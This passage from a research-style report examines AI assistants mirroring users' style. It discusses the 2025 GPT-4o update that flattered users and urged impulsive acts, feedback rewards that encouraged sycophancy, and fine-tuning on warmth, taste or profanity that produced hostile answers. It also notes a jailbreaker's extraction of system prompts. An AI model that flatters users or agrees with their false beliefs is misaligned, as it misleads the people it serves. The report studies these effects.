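The last four columns show how often the reward model picked the better answer in a standard test. Both methods nearly eliminated the bias, but deletion removed 57% of the data and made the reward model worse at everything else. The two-score method needed an adjustment for rare patterns because many batches of training data contained no bold. Without that adjustment, a milder correction for bold alone cut accuracy on chat to 84.2%.

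This method might even leave mirroring intact. When half the users write with emoji, a preference only for matching the user's style has no overall correlation with emoji, so the correction would have nothing to remove. Nobody seems to have tested this.

Developers can also add data instead of deleting it. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given bias, rewrote the losing answer to include it, and kept it as the loser. Further training on these pairs reduced the reward models' average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering their scores on the same standard test. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models hadn't favored either of these features more than people did, so training them on pairs in which it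 always lost was an overcorrection. If developers used this method on emoji, a reward model would learn to score answers with emoji lower even for users who write with them, unless the new pairs took the user's style into account.

Another option is to change how people rate. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness separately before the scores were averaged. Juzek and Ward suggest hiring a more varied group of raters or rebalancing the data afterwards, but tested neither.

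All these results concern reward models. Zhang and colleagues used their corrected reward model to rank existing assistants, and neither they nor Bharadwaj and colleagues report using a corrected one to train an assistant. Since small biases can grow during such training, a reward model that prefers lists 53% of the time might still produce an assistant that uses too many.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.4 Thinking mentioned creatures less often once the personality was gone, partly because its system prompt was gone too. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the company relied on an instruction in Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo reports that the instruction appeared twice and barred the model from mentioning goblins, pigeons or other creatures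 unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that launches Codex without the instruction, for users who want the creatures back.

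## Instructions to match the user, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can tell a model to mirror users' style with a written instruction, like the one OpenAI used to keep goblins out of Codex's replies. Users can't tell from the replies whether mirroring came from such an instruction or from training, which made it hard to explain the behavior of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The evidence points more to how OpenAI had trained the model than to an instruction to match the user's "vibe", which had looked like the cause.

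### Claude's rules on emoji and swearing

Anthropic publishes the Claude app's system prompts, which include some of its instructions about style. The prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, dated April 16, 2026, tells Claude not to use emoji unless the user asks for them or has just sent one, and not to swear unless the user asks for it or swears a lot (Anthropic, *System Prompts*, 2026). Even then, Claude should be "judicious" with emoji and swear "quite sparingly".

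The emoji and swearing rules are instructions to mirror, because they make Claude's style depend on the user's, though they permit a match rather than require it. The emoji rule depends only on the user's last message, so Claude should stop using emoji as soon as the user stops. A single curse from the user isn't enough for Claude to swear. Coordination scores compare each reply with the message before it, so they would detect the emoji rule's effect more easily than the swearing rule's.

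The emoji rule could make an assistant seem more responsive to its users without increasing its mirroring. For example, an assistant might use emoji in 30% of its replies to plain messages and 50% of its replies to messages with emoji. If the rule cut these rates to 0% and 20%, the gap would still be 20 percentage points. But plain messages would no longer get emoji in reply, so every emoji would look like a response to the user.

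Anthropic has also told Claude when not to mirror its users. The May 28 prompt for Claude Opus 4.8, given in English on Anthropic's Russian page *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), bars pet names such as "sweetheart" unless the user explicitly asks for them. Claude therefore shouldn't call a user "sweetheart" just because the user called it that. It may still use an emoji with a user who sends one.

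The swearing rule has lasted longer than the emoji rule. The emoji rule is missing from the prompt in Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), and from the tone sections of the prompts in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). It remains in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.6 system prompts* (2026), for an older model that people can still choose:

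| Model | Date of prompt | Emoji rule | Swearing rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | April 16, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Opus 4.8 | May 28, 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| Fable 5 | June 9, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Opus 5 | November 9, 2026 | No | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 | November 9, 2026 | Yes | Yes |

The last two prompts have the same date. Someone who switched between those models in November 2026 could therefore see a change in emoji use that came from the instructions, the training or both.

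Dropping a rule doesn't necessarily change what the assistant does. In *Comparing system prompts across Claude versions*, dbreunig (2025) argues that many of Anthropic's short instructions are hot-fixes, which suppress a problem until the company has a more robust solution. The prompt for Claude 4 left out all the previous version's hot-fixes, including one for counting the R's in "strawberry", yet the new model still counted them correctly. The prompts don't include a reason for dropping the emoji rule. Anthropic's newer models may already have used few emoji, or the company may no longer have minded them.

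Anthropic added a different sort of rule for Fable 5.1, one that fits the reply to the situation rather than to the user's style. The model should leave out formatting in friendly, personal or emotional chats because formatting makes them feel more formal and professional. Someone who describes a divorce in formal paragraphs should get a reply without headings, and so should someone who writes "he left 😭".

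The published prompts are incomplete, however. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company publishes only one version of each current model's core prompt, the one used in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Fable 5.1 about a rule that he couldn't find in the published text. According to its reply, the rule came from extra blocks of instructions, which vary with the features in use. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but Anthropic confirms that it uses other versions, and some of those could still contain an emoji rule.

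### Six days in April

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's summary, it describes a warm, empathetic and helpful default style and gives guidance on how to adapt that style. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts of the GPT-4o update, notes that the Model Spec also explicitly discourages sycophancy. So an assistant that followed the Model Spec could change its tone for a user but shouldn't flatter them.

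OpenAI wanted the update to make ChatGPT's default personality feel more intuitive and effective, according to its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. The new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it.

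Some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in its tone and style, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, and its research on mirroring and emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its launch checks. It weighed the testers' concerns against users' approval of the update and decided to launch.

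The GPT-4o update began rolling out on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering. It also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, repeats an example from Reddit in which GPT-4o called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius".

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as expected, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

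OpenAI hadn't published either prompt, but a well-known jailbreaker (someone who gets models to break their rules) had extracted both from ChatGPT. Willison (2025) posted the differences on April 29 in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. The original prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone over the conversation, followed by "Try to match the user's vibe, tone, and generally how they are speaking." The replacement dropped this passage and told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly" and to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

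### How much the prompt explains

The instruction to match the user was an obvious possible cause of the problem, partly because OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin, quoted by Willison, had said when announcing the first fix that the company launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". On April 30 Willison noted that OpenAI hadn't confirmed whether dropping the "vibe" line was part of the fix, but he decided to believe that it was.

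Willison later added a correction to his comparison of the prompts. He reports that OpenAI confirmed the phrase wasn't the cause, and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround while the company restored the old model. Other observers had told him that the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. His report of OpenAI's position is secondhand, but it fits the company's own account on May 2, which describes the prompt change as a quick way to reduce the harm and traces the problem to training.

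The correction also makes the extracted text more credible. A model asked to reveal its prompt could misquote it or invent text, but OpenAI would have had little reason to discuss the phrase if the prompt had never contained it.

If the phrase was already in the prompt before the update, the events amount to a rough experiment:

| Model | Prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier GPT-4o | "Vibe" line | More balanced |
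| Updated GPT-4o | "Vibe" line | Noticeably more sycophantic |
| Updated GPT-4o | Warning against flattery | Less harm, if the fix worked as OpenAI intended |

The first two rows have the same line but different models, so the line alone can't explain the change. The last two have the same model but different prompts, but a prompt can reduce a problem it didn't cause, just as the Codex instruction suppressed goblins that came from training. OpenAI removed the "vibe" line and added the warning at the same time, so this comparison can't show which edit helped more.

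The line could still have made things worse. Matching someone's tone is different from agreeing with them, but the two are easy to confuse when the user is excited. If someone writes "omg i'm quitting my job to sell bread!!", an assistant could match the tone and still object, with "ooh ok but do you have savings??". But "omg YES do it" matches the excitement better. A model that had just learned to please its users might be more likely to follow "match the user's vibe" by agreeing. To check, OpenAI would have to run both models with both prompts, and with a prompt that only removed the line. OpenAI doesn't report such a test in either of its accounts.

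### How much the reward explains

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and the other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback can favor agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how a new signal can reverse the effect of an old one. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 0.3 lower than a candid one, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal gets a share w of the total weight, flattery changes the combined reward by

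(1 − w) × (−0.3) + w × 0.5

Using the formula for optimal training with β = 0.1, and a starting model that flatters in 10% of its answers, the results are:

| Weight on thumbs | Change in reward from flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.3 | 0.6% |
| 25% | −0.1 | 3.9% |
| 50% | +0.1 | 23% |

All these numbers are invented, but they illustrate how feedback could have made GPT-4o more sycophantic even if the primary reward opposed flattery as strongly as before.

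The A/B tests were unlikely to catch this. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the measures it uses in such tests, and it had already trained the model to get favorable feedback of this kind. If people tend to give a thumbs-up to flattery, a more flattering model will do better on that measure.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but the company presents it as an early assessment. Restoring the old model undid every change at once, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem but doesn't show that the thumbs signal did. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The most direct test would be to train the same update again without the thumbs signal, and neither account mentions such a test.

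The two accounts differ slightly about the feedback. According to the first, OpenAI regularly uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, and it focused too much on short-term feedback. According to the second, the update added a reward signal based on this data. Both could be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way.

The GPT-4o update is decent evidence that user feedback can encourage flattery, but it provides almost none on whether users reward an assistant for matching their style. Thumbs feedback could also reward matching because, unlike many crowd-workers' ratings, it comes from the person the assistant is talking to. But OpenAI doesn't report that GPT-4o matched its users' style more after the update.

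OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let concerns about personality block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It did not promise to add tests for mirroring.

### Letting users choose the style

OpenAI also promised to give users more control, including a choice of several default personalities, because it reasoned that one default couldn't suit all 500 million people using ChatGPT each week. Users could already write custom instructions. In November 2025 the company introduced the tones Professional, Candid and Quirky, according to Çıtak's *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality* (2025). A month later it added separate settings for warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists. iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* (2025) describes these as dropdown menus with the options "More", "Less" and "Default".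 OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026.

The Claude app also lets people save preferences about tone and choose a writing style. All these settings change the default style for one person. Somebody who asks for fewer emoji should get fewer, whether or not they use emoji themselves.

Such settings can look like mirroring in records of conversations. Suppose an assistant that never mirrors puts emoji in 30% of its replies, or 80% if the user has chosen "More". If half of emoji users choose "More" and nobody else does, emoji will appear in 55% of replies to emoji users and 30% of replies to everyone else. A researcher who couldn't see the settings might report 25 percentage points of mirroring. Comparing the replies to each person's messages with and without emoji would reveal the mistake, because emoji would be equally common in both.

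### Telling instructions from training

Researchers can separate the effects of instructions from those of training by running the same model through its API, the interface developers use to build their own products. Anthropic states that the Claude app's system prompts don't apply to the API. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 through the API which model it was, it answered only that it was Claude, made by Anthropic, because it didn't have the details in the app's prompt.

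To test for mirroring, researchers could write each question in two versions, one with emoji and one without, and keep the meaning the same. They would send both versions to the model with no system prompt, with a neutral one, and with an instruction to match the user's style. They could also add the app's published prompt, then calculate a coordination score for each condition. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

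| System prompt | Emoji in replies to emoji | Emoji in replies to plain text | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 20% | .05 |
| Neutral | 24% | 14% | .05 |
| Match the user | 70% | 4% | .33 |
| App's published prompt | 16% | 0% | .08 |

Because half the messages contain emoji, coordination is half the gap between the two rates. The score of .05 with no prompt reflects mirroring that the model learned in training. The neutral prompt, which tests whether simply having a system prompt changes the replies, makes emoji rarer but does not change mirroring. The instruction to match adds .28 to the neutral score. If the real app scored well above .08 on the same messages, the extra mirroring would have to come from something else, such as unpublished instructions, memory or the user's settings.

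The test would need about 290 replies to each version of the messages to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 30% at the usual significance level. Researchers would also have to make sure that the API and the app were running the same version of the model.

Tests of instructions to match the user should measure more than emoji, because models may find some instructions about style easier to follow than others. In the tests by Durandard and colleagues, even an explicit request to match function words, such as articles and prepositions, barely raised a small Llama model's score. A model could follow the emoji rule perfectly and still fail to match the user's function words.

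Even if a model clearly mirrors its users without a system prompt, that doesn't show which stage of training caused the mirroring. Finding out would require copies of the model saved between the stages. Outsiders can get these for some open models, but for ChatGPT or Claude they would need the developer's help.

Existing data from these products can't replace the test. The Washington Post's count of emoji in ChatGPT messages covers June 2024 to July 2025, which includes days when ChatGPT's system prompt included an instruction to match its users. Appel and colleagues had data from both the Claude app and its API, so they could compare how closely Claude matched its users in each. But developers who use the API write their own system prompts and often give Claude different work, so a difference between the two could come from the tasks as easily as from Anthropic's instructions.

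## Whether training on style changes how an assistant behaves

Developers who train an assistant to write in a new style usually want its judgment to stay the same. One view is that this is realistic because style affects only wording, so the same judgment can be expressed as "nah it's not the salt 😅" or "Salt is unlikely to be the cause." Another view is that a model learns from pretraining which sorts of people write in which ways, so training it on a style also gives it other traits of those people. Several experiments have found changes in behavior after training on tone or taste, but researchers disagree about whether the style itself caused them.

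The idea that a style brings other traits with it relies on the same reasoning that explains mirroring in pretrained models. Suppose, using invented figures, that the pretraining text contains two kinds of advisers. Comforters write warmly in 80% of their replies and correct 40% of a friend's mistakes, while instructors write warmly in 10% and correct 90%. A model that behaves like a comforter 10% of the time and like an instructor otherwise will correct 85% of mistakes. One warm reply multiplies the odds that its writer is a comforter by eight, which raises the probability from 10% to 47%. The expected rate of corrections then falls to 66%, even if nobody rewards the model for agreeing with people.

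If the warm reply also corrects a mistake, the probability of a comforter rises only to 28%, and the expected rate of corrections falls only to 76%. So the size of that fall should depend on what the warm examples contain as well as how warm they are.

### Five models trained to be warm

The most detailed test is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, April 2026). The researchers started with 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. They told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while preserving their exact meaning and factual accuracy. The warm style included empathy, inclusive pronouns, validating language and an informal register.

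The researchers then fine-tuned five models to imitate the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 (32 billion parameters), and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models seemed warmer.

The test questions had known answers, and the original models got between 4% and 35% of them wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the average error rate on all four tasks:

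| Test | Subject | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the increase was 7.4 points. The increases of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract must come from particular models or harder conditions, since none of the four averages reaches 9.

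Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions, such as a statement that the user was sad. In some versions the user suggested a wrong answer, for example by asking for the capital of France and adding "I think the answer is London." The gap between the warm and original models changed as follows:

| Added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
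| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger, happiness and closeness to the model made no significant difference.

Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point increase in errors when users expressed false beliefs. In the same analysis, warm models' error rates were 6.8 points higher even when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so the false belief added only about 4 points. A tendency to agree can't easily explain why a warm model gets more trivia wrong when the user hasn't suggested an answer. Perhaps people who write warmly are also less precise, or perhaps the fine-tuning damaged the models.

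### Whether the warmth or the fine-tuning did it

Ibrahim and colleagues found little general damage to the warm models. These did about as well as the originals on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models and the originals refused harmful requests at similar rates. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

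The most important check was training models on the same conversations in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reported this check for Qwen and the larger Llama, and the *Nature* version added GPT-4o. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 below. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions.

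This is good evidence that fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't by itself damage a model. It doesn't completely isolate the effect of warmth, because cold replies are also more concise and direct, which may help with factual questions. The researchers also had to use a lower learning rate for the cold version of GPT-4o, so its training was gentler.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, ran a more direct control in which models learned from the original replies, with no change of tone. They rebuilt the dataset from the same source at about ten times the size and trained three models of about 8 billion parameters. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the three tests of factual knowledge that both teams used. The first number is for the original replies and the second for the warm ones:

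| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 / −9 | −9 / −6 | −3 / −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 / −6 | −5 / −9 | −14 / −5 |
| MedQA | −2 / −3 | −3 / −4 | −10 / −9 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones, so warmth made no overall difference. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the model's later tasks. The training data came from ShareGPT, which consists of long conversations, while the tests consist of single questions.

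However, distribution shift alone can't explain the *Nature* results, because the cold models trained on the same conversations and kept their accuracy. The larger dataset may itself have reduced accuracy more, hiding a smaller effect of warmth. Alternatively, small models may lose more accuracy from such training, as the smallest Llama did in the earlier study.

Shi and colleagues' sycophancy test also couldn't show much further harm, because the three models already gave the sycophantic answer at least 93% of the time before any fine-tuning.

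Their next experiment supports their explanation for factual accuracy but not for honesty. They built 4,803 training examples that resembled the tests, and GPT-4o wrote a reply to each, either always warm or in a tone that suited the task. Warm training now changed the scores in the three factual tests by no more than 3 points. But it made all three models less honest by a measure that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure:

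| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone suited to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Qwen's 9-point drop could be chance, since there were only 125 questions, but the larger drops are hard to reconcile with the researchers' claim that warmth isn't the root cause. Tone may still not fully explain them, because GPT-4o wrote these replies from scratch and the warm ones may have conceded more to the user in substance.

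Instructing a model to write in a certain style can also change its accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues put their warmth instructions in a system prompt instead of training on them, accuracy fell by less and not as consistently. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the same style of prompt cut GPT-4o-mini's score on TriviaQA from 73% to 62%. But it raised the smaller Llama's score in mathematics from 39% to 65%, probably because the detailed prompt encouraged the model to reason in steps.

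The best evidence on current models comes from *FIGS* (2026), which compares system prompts in a test of sycophancy over several turns. One prompt combined rules for holding a position under pressure with a neutral register. Another kept those rules but asked for proportionate warmth and for recognition of what the user had disclosed. The table shows how often each model was sycophantic:

| Model | Baseline prompt | Warm prompt with rules |
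|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

A warm assistant therefore doesn't have to be more sycophantic than it was before. But the neutral prompt with the same rules reduced sycophancy by a further 5 to 18 points, so warmth still seems to increase it. Some of that difference could come from the extra instruction about disclosures.

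### Training on taste and swearing

Other researchers have trained models on harmless but unusual material and found that the models' answers to unrelated questions changed. They were following up on *Emergent Misalignment*, which reported that models trained to write insecure code began to give harmful or hostile answers to ordinary questions. The effect disappeared when the code was identical but the user had asked for it for educational purposes. Only the implied motive had changed, which fits the theory that a model learns what kind of speaker would give such an answer.

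Woodruff's *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a research note from August 2025, extends this to taste. Woodruff trained GPT-4.1 on replies expressing unpopular preferences in music, architecture and other arts. The replies contained nothing harmful, but the trained model gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time in the tests from the original work. Training on popular preferences had a notably smaller effect. Unpopular preferences still caused misalignment when the replies expressed them mildly or explained them at length, and the results also held for Qwen 2.5 32B.

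The comparison with popular tastes suggests that the model associates unpopular taste with a generally contrary person. A commenter objected that the model may have learned to say unpopular things, some of which are also bad. Flat Earth theory and selling fake designer handbags are both unpopular, for example. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need questions where the decent answer is also the unpopular one.

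Distribution shift is a possible explanation here too. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026), a position paper, reports misalignment in Llama 3.1 8B after training on Woodruff-style preferences and on harmless scatological answers. A commenter on *will any crap cause emergent misalignment*, which describes the original scatological experiment, suggested that further training may simply undo some of a model's safety training. Training on popular tastes only partly controls for this, since a model presumably has to change more to produce answers it would rarely have given.

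Training on swearing comes closer to testing style alone. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one on polite answers to requests for information about Wikipedia topics and the other on versions of those answers with swear words added. One model wrote the polite answers, and another added the swearing without changing the facts. Two models then screened the results for hostility and other problems, which left about 2,000 examples.

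The swearing model became rude and sometimes incoherent, but rarely malicious. When a user wrote "hey I feel bored", it insulted them and then offered to help. The author reviewed the 75 answers that an automatic grader had scored as most misaligned and judged only a few clearly malicious (the post says "1075", probably a misprint for 10 of 75). The copy trained on polite answers gave no malicious answers.

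All the answers seemed to the author to be consistent with a person who swears a lot. We would expect this if the model inferred a type of speaker from the style, and it suggests that the harm depends on which type of speaker the style implies. However, the result comes from one small model and relies mostly on one person's judgment.

### Character training and directions inside the model

Companies now train styles and attitudes deliberately. Ibrahim and colleagues define character training, or persona training, as methods that shape how a model responds rather than just what information it provides. Unlike in role-play, the model remains an AI assistant. Character training uses the usual post-training methods, so a trait can spread beyond its intended setting, as happened with OpenAI's goblins.

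Whether two traits change together may depend on how the model represents them. As a model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can average the activations for warm replies, subtract the average for neutral ones, and treat the difference as a direction that represents warmth. *MONICA* (2025) uses the term persona vectors for directions that represent personality traits. Researchers can strengthen a trait by adding its vector to the activations as the model writes, or weaken it by subtracting the vector.

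If the directions for warmth and compliance overlap, making a model warmer could also make it more compliant. Let w and c be the two directions, each scaled to a length of 1. Moving the activations a distance t along w also moves them a distance

t × (w · c)

along c, where w · c is the cosine of the angle between the directions. With a cosine of 0.3, moving 5 units towards warmth moves the model 1.5 units towards compliance. At a right angle, the cosine is zero and compliance doesn't change. The first view, that style is a surface, would be correct for traits at right angles.

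*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) provides suggestive evidence of such an overlap. Warmth training made models easier to jailbreak, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues reported unchanged refusal rates. The teams used different tests, and a model can keep refusing plain requests while becoming easier to manipulate.

Cheung and Yang then rewrote the user messages in the training conversations to be disagreeable and paired them with warm, calming replies. On four models, this reduced harmful output compared with ordinary warmth training, while the models stayed warm. It also seemed to reduce the overlap between the two directions. The method resembles the warm corrections in the comforter example, since both show that a speaker can be warm without giving in.

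The strength of the link also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compares agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open models with up to 20 billion parameters. Agreeable personas increased sycophancy much more in Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B than in Granite 3.3 2B or GPT-OSS 20B. For some models, a persona reduced sycophancy compared with a generic prompt. However, these personas don't isolate style, since agreeing with the user may be part of playing an agreeable character.

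### How style changes the judgment of content

Style can also influence an assistant's behavior through the people who rate it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had models write answers that varied in assertiveness and found that assertiveness skewed how many factual errors people perceived. Consistent with this, Findeis and colleagues found in more recent Chatbot Arena data that voters favored confident statements, though an answer may be confident because it is right.

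A bias of this kind would reward assertiveness most when the answer is wrong. Suppose an answer loses 1 point of reward when raters notice an error, and they notice 60% of errors in hedged answers but only 40% in assertive ones (invented figures). A wrong answer then loses 0.6 points on average if it is hedged and 0.4 if it is assertive, while a correct answer loses nothing in either style. Training on these ratings would teach the assistant to sound surer, entirely because of how its wrong answers were rated.

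Automatic graders can have the same problem. In the swearing experiment, the original grader gave a harmless but profane answer about a seed vault in Svalbard only 10 out of 100 for alignment. The author switched to another model and told it to judge substance rather than tone, but the new grader still penalized swearing. A developer using such a grader could wrongly conclude that a change of style had made the assistant dangerous.

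This is less likely to have distorted the warmth results. GPT-4o graded those responses too, but the questions had known answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues checked its grades against human judgments of 470 outputs.

### From matching style to matching opinions

The models in the warmth experiments learned to be warm with everybody. In terms of the emoji formula, the training changed d, the default style, and the researchers didn't measure m, the response to the user's own style. The experiments therefore don't show that an assistant that mirrors its users will also agree with them. A mirroring assistant would answer a curt user curtly, which might make it less sycophantic with that user if warmth causes sycophancy.

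No study described so far measures both stylistic mirroring and agreement with false beliefs in the same model's replies, so none establishes that one causes the other. The regression by Sharma and colleagues comes closest. It suggests that raters may reward both, but an assistant could learn one without the other.

Two separate studies together give a weak reason to doubt that style matching and sycophancy are closely linked. Blevins and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally match a conversation's style less than pretrained ones do. If style matching were the main cause of sycophancy, tuning should usually reduce sycophancy. But in tests by Yang and colleagues, training models to imitate example answers raised sycophancy in some cases and lowered it in others. This evidence is weak partly because the two teams studied different models.

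Giving a model a profile of the user can make it agree with them more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that inappropriate agreement also rose when the model had read a conversation with a different person, while a long analytical text slightly reduced it. Some of the effect therefore seems to come from having a social conversation in the context, rather than from matching the user.

If researchers found that mirroring and agreement rise together, part of the correlation could come from how they measure style. When a user writes "I think the Earth is flat", an assistant that agrees might reply "You're right, the Earth is flat", which repeats much of the user's wording. If it disagreed, it might reply "The Earth is not flat", which adds a negation the user didn't use. An assistant that agreed more would therefore score higher on some measures of style matching without having adapted its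 style.

A better test would start with accurate replies, each written in a casual and a formal version. One copy of a model would be trained on replies that match each user's register, and another on the same mix of casual and formal replies, assigned to users at random. Both copies would see the same facts and the same number of casual replies, so if the copy trained to mirror agreed with more false beliefs, mirroring would be the likely cause. Researchers could also check whether that copy agreed more with casual users than with formal ones, which would suggest that the casual register was responsible.

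### Comfort, comprehension and trust

An assistant that mirrors its user's style can be easier to understand. For example, answering a child's question in a child's vocabulary is more useful than answering in the language of a textbook. Some experiments that Brandt and Wang cite suggest that matching also makes a conversation more comfortable, though people in their own experiment preferred the chatbot with a constant style.

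Avoiding warmth altogether also has a drawback. In *FIGS*, models given the neutral prompt that minimized sycophancy failed to give appropriate validation in 8% to 42% of cases, depending on the model, while those given the warm prompt failed in at most 2 of 110. Shi and colleagues found that training on warm ShareGPT replies raised the smaller Llama's average score for answering mental-health questions from 3.47 to 4.28, while training on the original replies lowered it to 3.25. GPT-4o assigned these scores, so they may partly reflect a bias toward a warm tone.

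A familiar style could make people trust an assistant more than its accuracy warrants. Suppose an assistant gets 10% of its answers wrong and the user catches half of the errors, so 5% of its answers are wrong and unnoticed. If a friendlier style raised the error rate by 7.4 points, as warmth training did on average, and the user checked less carefully and caught only 30% of errors, about 12% of answers would be wrong and unnoticed. If the style instead left accuracy unchanged and made the reasoning easier to follow, the user might catch 70% of errors, and the share would fall to 3%.

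All of these figures except the 7.4 are invented. Matching users' style doesn't always increase their trust. In the experiment by Basoah and colleagues, speakers of African American English placed more trust in the assistant that wrote standard English. Satisfaction ratings don't show whether users' trust is well placed, so an experiment on mirroring should include some wrong answers and count how many of them users accept.
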